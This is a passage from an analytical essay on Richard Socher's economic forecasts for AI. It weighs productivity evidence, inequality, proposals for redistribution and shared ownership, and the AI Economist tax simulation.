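In a post on X in May, Socher predicted more broadly that everyone will be more productive once AI has settled. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for its own laboratory. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

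The economist Jason Furman found a much smaller effect on the American economy as a whole in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). He estimated that building data centres had so far raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These gains come from spending and would appear even if nobody did anything useful with the data centres. He called the signs of actual productivity gains "debatable and not large".

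Both findings can be right. OpenAI counts completed tasks, which overstates the time saved. Suppose a researcher hands over ten three-hour tasks and the agents complete 46% of them, saving about 14 hours. If checking each of the ten takes half an hour, the net saving is about 9 hours out of 30. Few other employers would find it worthwhile to use as much AI as OpenAI does. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, roughly two weeks' pay for a typical full-time American worker. AI researchers are also a tiny part of the workforce. If the people who produce 2% of GDP became 50% more productive, GDP would rise by only 1%. Their discoveries could eventually add far more, but only after someone turned them into products.

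Socher has some historical support here. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their buildings around the motors. So weak productivity figures in 2026 do not prove him wrong. But he has not said how anyone would know that AI has settled, and he cannot rely on a forty-year delay while his publisher advertises a century of breakthroughs in ten years. If economists are still debating in the early 2030s whether the gains exist, his forecast will be very doubtful.

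## Inequality, the transition and redistribution

If AI leads to ten times as many discoveries, it could enrich nearly everyone or mostly the people who own the machines. Socher expects the gains to spread, mainly because technology tends to give ordinary people what only the rich used to have. In his 2026 interview with Thought Economics, he suggested predicting future products by looking at what the wealthiest people buy and picking out whatever is scarce because it takes intelligence or technology to provide. He said that most people could never afford a private chauffeur but can now afford an Uber. AI has given them a personal assistant, and he expects tutors to follow, along with medical teams that read all the latest research and focus only on one patient's health.

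He thinks the past followed the same pattern. He said rags-to-riches stories have become rarer because machines now make clothes so cheaply that even the poor no longer have to wear rags. He was surprised that people on the political left don't embrace technology more.

Much of this is true. A teenager who can ask a patient tutor about algebra at midnight has something few families could have bought in 1990. But people on the left usually care about other kinds of equality too, and cheap tutors may do little for those.

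### The same tutor on a smaller income

People can be unequal in income, wealth, access to services and bargaining power, meaning the ability to win better terms by refusing worse ones. Access to services can become more equal while the other three become less equal.

Suppose a translator earns $60,000 a year and spends $24,000 of it on rent, while an investor earns $300,000 a year from shares in technology companies. AI improves, and both families get the same excellent tutor for $20 a month. The translator's agency now uses software for first drafts and cuts her pay to $48,000. She accepts because every other agency has the same software. The investor's income rises to $450,000.

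The tutoring the two families' children get is now more similar than ever. But the investor's income has gone from five times the translator's to more than nine times, and the translator has a third less to spend after rent. She is better off only if the new services are worth more than $12,000 a year to her, and she can't use them to pay her rent.

Socher's own argument about the physical bottleneck makes rent a problem for him. If hands-on work grows relatively expensive, so will houses, hip operations and nursery places, which take up much of a poorer family's budget. His access argument works best for advice and information. It works less well for chauffeurs, because most Ubers still have a human driver. The passenger gets a cheap ride, but the driver may have little power to ask for higher pay.

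### Luddites and illustrators

Socher told Thought Economics that transitions like this one can be painful and, "in the wrong social context", can become violent. He called it understandable that illustrators hate the AI pictures that undercut them. He also acknowledged that few people have the luxury of thinking about the long-term future, because most are thinking about next month's food. He said that even a job they hate gives them meaning, because it keeps their families alive.

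Socher's examples of the cheap T-shirt and the angry Luddite both come from the textile industry. Two centuries of cheap clothes did little for the weavers that industry ruined, so whether "humanity was better off" is the wrong way to judge the effect on them, or the effect of AI on an illustrator with twenty working years left.

The history supports his remark about social context. When the Luddites began breaking machines in 1811, British law banned trade unions, so workers had few peaceful ways to bargain over how employers used the machines. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Today's illustrators can organise, sue and vote, which makes violence less likely. They also have a grievance that the weavers lacked, because companies trained image generators on illustrators' pictures, usually without paying them.

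### What Socher wants governments to do

Socher's proposals are sympathetic but short. In *AI will disrupt every industry*, an interview that seems to date from early 2023, Heuer asked him what people would do when AI and robots took their jobs. Socher said society needed to find solutions for lifelong learning, because nobody could expect to learn a skill in their twenties and use it unchanged for thirty to fifty years. In the long term, he trusted people to find interesting new things to do.

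He told Bechtle the same year that job changes would at first put a lot of pressure on social systems and that "governments will have to step in". He thought Germany was in a good position, but only if it was willing to use AI. In the 20VC interview that August, according to Deciphr's transcript, he said only that support and retraining for displaced workers "would be nice". By 2026, he said that people need such support.

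He has not said who should pay for them, how much each person should get or for how long. He also has no known position, in English or German, on universal basic income, taxes on capital or shared ownership of AI companies. He may have given one in 20VC's *Foundation Models* (2025), an April podcast episode with about eight minutes on how society and economics need to change.

The cost depends heavily on the missing numbers. Paying a million displaced workers $30,000 a year for two years would cost $60 billion, less than 1% of annual US federal spending. Paying ten million people at the same rate for five years would cost $1.5 trillion. A government could fund the first without much trouble, but the second would require large new taxes or a lot of borrowing.

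How long displaced people need support depends on which of Socher's forecasts comes true. If AI affects jobs as the tractor did, they will need help until they find other work. If Recursive builds AI that outperforms all of humanity, some may never find work that pays enough, and a two-year retraining grant would only postpone the problem.

In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, the policy writer Bruenig (2026) argues that societies already know how to deal with inequality and insecurity, and that productive technology makes the solutions easier to afford. Most Americans have no job at any given time, since they are children, pensioners or full-time carers, and the country already supports them, if imperfectly. This offers some support for Socher's brevity, since on this view he doesn't need to invent a solution. But a country that knows how to run a welfare state may still not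 have an adequate one. Most American states pay unemployment benefits for no more than about six months, which is little time to change professions.

### Proposals that name a payer

Other technology leaders have been more specific. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had compared its proposed reforms to the New Deal in a 13-page policy paper. According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), the proposals included a public wealth fund, taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labour, and a four-day week. The investor Vinod Khosla wants to tax capital gains at the same rate as wages and use the money to exempt lower earners from income tax. Jeff Bezos would exempt the bottom half of earners, but that group already pays only about 3% of federal income tax, and an exemption would not help people who have lost all their income.

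OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now prefers "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of AI's computing power instead of a fixed payment. This is close to Socher's access argument, except that people could sell their share. The share's value would depend on the price of computing, so a translator who relied on it to pay her rent would be taking a risk.

A June commentary in Fortune (2026) argued against special taxes on AI, saying that existing taxes already reach the gains. Investors can owe capital gains tax when they sell their shares, and data centre owners pay property tax. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has many data centres, was able to lower taxes on its residents in 2025 partly because of this revenue. The argument is fair for Loudoun County, but that revenue does little for an illustrator in Ohio. Investors who never sell can also avoid capital gains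 tax, because under American law the taxable gain disappears when they die and their heirs inherit the shares.

In *On AI*, Gene Sperling (2026), who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama on the economy, objects to the whole approach of sending everyone money. He complains that Silicon Valley offered basic income as a way to live with permanently higher joblessness instead of preventing it, and he wants full employment to be the goal. Socher's own remark about meaning helps his case, because a monthly payment can feed a family but doesn't give anyone the satisfaction of providing for it. But full employment is not enough either, since the translator kept her job and still lost a fifth of her pay.

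### Who owns the machines

The critics' deeper worry is that income will depend less on wages and more on ownership. Berggruen and Gardels, who co-founded a think tank in Los Angeles, argue in *Universal Basic Capital* that as machines create more of the value, their owners will collect more of it. By 2024 the richest tenth of Americans owned 93% of the country's shares. Berggruen and Gardels cite the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality rises when the return on capital exceeds the economy's growth rate, because people who live off investments then get richer faster than people who live off wages.

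They think basic income doesn't change this mechanism, because it redistributes money only after the owners have earned it. But a tax on capital to fund a basic income would also lower the owners' returns. They propose instead to give everyone an investment account in a large fund. Australia has required employers to pay into such accounts since 1992, and the accounts now hold more than the country produces in a year.

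It is difficult to raise enough money soon enough. At a 4% annual return, the translator would need $300,000 of capital to replace the $12,000 a year she lost. The accounts that Congress created in 2025 give eligible children $1,000, which would grow to about $2,400 in today's money by age 18 if it earned 5% a year above inflation. Berggruen and Gardels also discuss a 1% tax on the revenue that large technology companies earn from Californians' data. Based on 2021 figures, it would have raised $434 million a year, or about $14 per adult. They point out that the rate could be higher and that the companies have grown since, but even fifty times as much would pay each adult only about $700 a year.

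Shared ownership is a good response to a permanent fall in the importance of wages, provided a government starts decades in advance. It works too slowly for a sudden transition, when unemployment benefits and wage subsidies would help much sooner. A government that doesn't know which of these changes it faces probably needs both kinds of policy.

### Whether anyone can steer the technology

The economist Daron Acemoglu wants to intervene earlier, in the technology itself. In *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*, Acemoglu (2026) argues that digital technology has increased inequality over the past forty years, and that AI can avoid doing the same if societies redirect it from excessive automation to "pro-worker AI". He, David Autor and Simon Johnson define this as technologies that make human skills and expertise more valuable (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2026). Acemoglu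 told Angelo (2026) that something different from yourself is best used as a complement, not a replacement.

Socher's managers of AI would fit this definition if their judgement became more valuable. Recursive fits the definition badly because it aims to improve AI with as little human involvement as possible.

The economists Joshua Gans, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb argued in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating one person's task can augment someone else. Satellite navigation, for instance, automated the street knowledge that taxi drivers had spent years acquiring, and so allowed many other people to drive for a living. A government that had discouraged navigation software to protect skilled drivers would have kept people with fewer options out of the job. It is also hard to tell in advance which inventions will help which workers. Acemoglu could answer that the old drivers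 still lost the value of their expertise and that the new ones are easy to replace. But Gans's objection makes it much harder to write a rule that favours augmentation, because the same program can automate one person's work and augment another's.

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to trade unions, blames slow wage growth on deliberate policy choices that gave employers too much power, and holds that technology had little to do with it. Berggruen and Gardels use the institute's figures, an 86% rise in American productivity since 1979 against 27% for hourly pay, to argue that workers need capital. The same gap could equally mean that workers need stronger unions. A union might have helped the translator keep some of the savings from the software, which neither a cheaper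 tutor nor a retraining course would have given her.

### The AI Economist

Socher has also co-authored research on redistribution, though it is easy to read too much into it. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2020) simulated a small economy in which four workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some workers earn more per house than others. Each worker is a program that learns by trial and error to earn coins without working too hard. Another program, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income bracket and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner also learns by trial and error, as it tries different rates and adjusts them based on how the workers respond.

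The planner's score is equality multiplied by productivity. If the workers produce 100 coins and equality is 0.5, where 1 means equal incomes, the score is 50. Taxes that cut production to 90 but increase equality to 0.7 would raise the score to 63. The learned taxes scored 16% higher than the best alternative, a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, and beat an untaxed market and a version of the American federal income tax by more. They combined a higher top rate with larger net payments to the poorest, and remained effective even when workers learned to game the tax system. When human players replaced the simulated workers, however, a learned schedule achieved about the same trade-off between equality and productivity as Saez's formula. The journal version, published in *Science Advances* in 2022, added a test on a simpler economy where the best tax is already known from theory,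 and the method found that tax.

The result doesn't show that Socher favors a high top tax rate. The researchers chose the score, and one that gave more weight to productivity would have led to different taxes. The simulated workers also can't emigrate or hide their income offshore, as real high earners sometimes do. Nor does the result support his forecasts about jobs, because the simulation has no employers who could dismiss workers and no machines that compete with them. Nobody in it owns shares, so it also leaves out the income that worries Berggruen and Gardels most.
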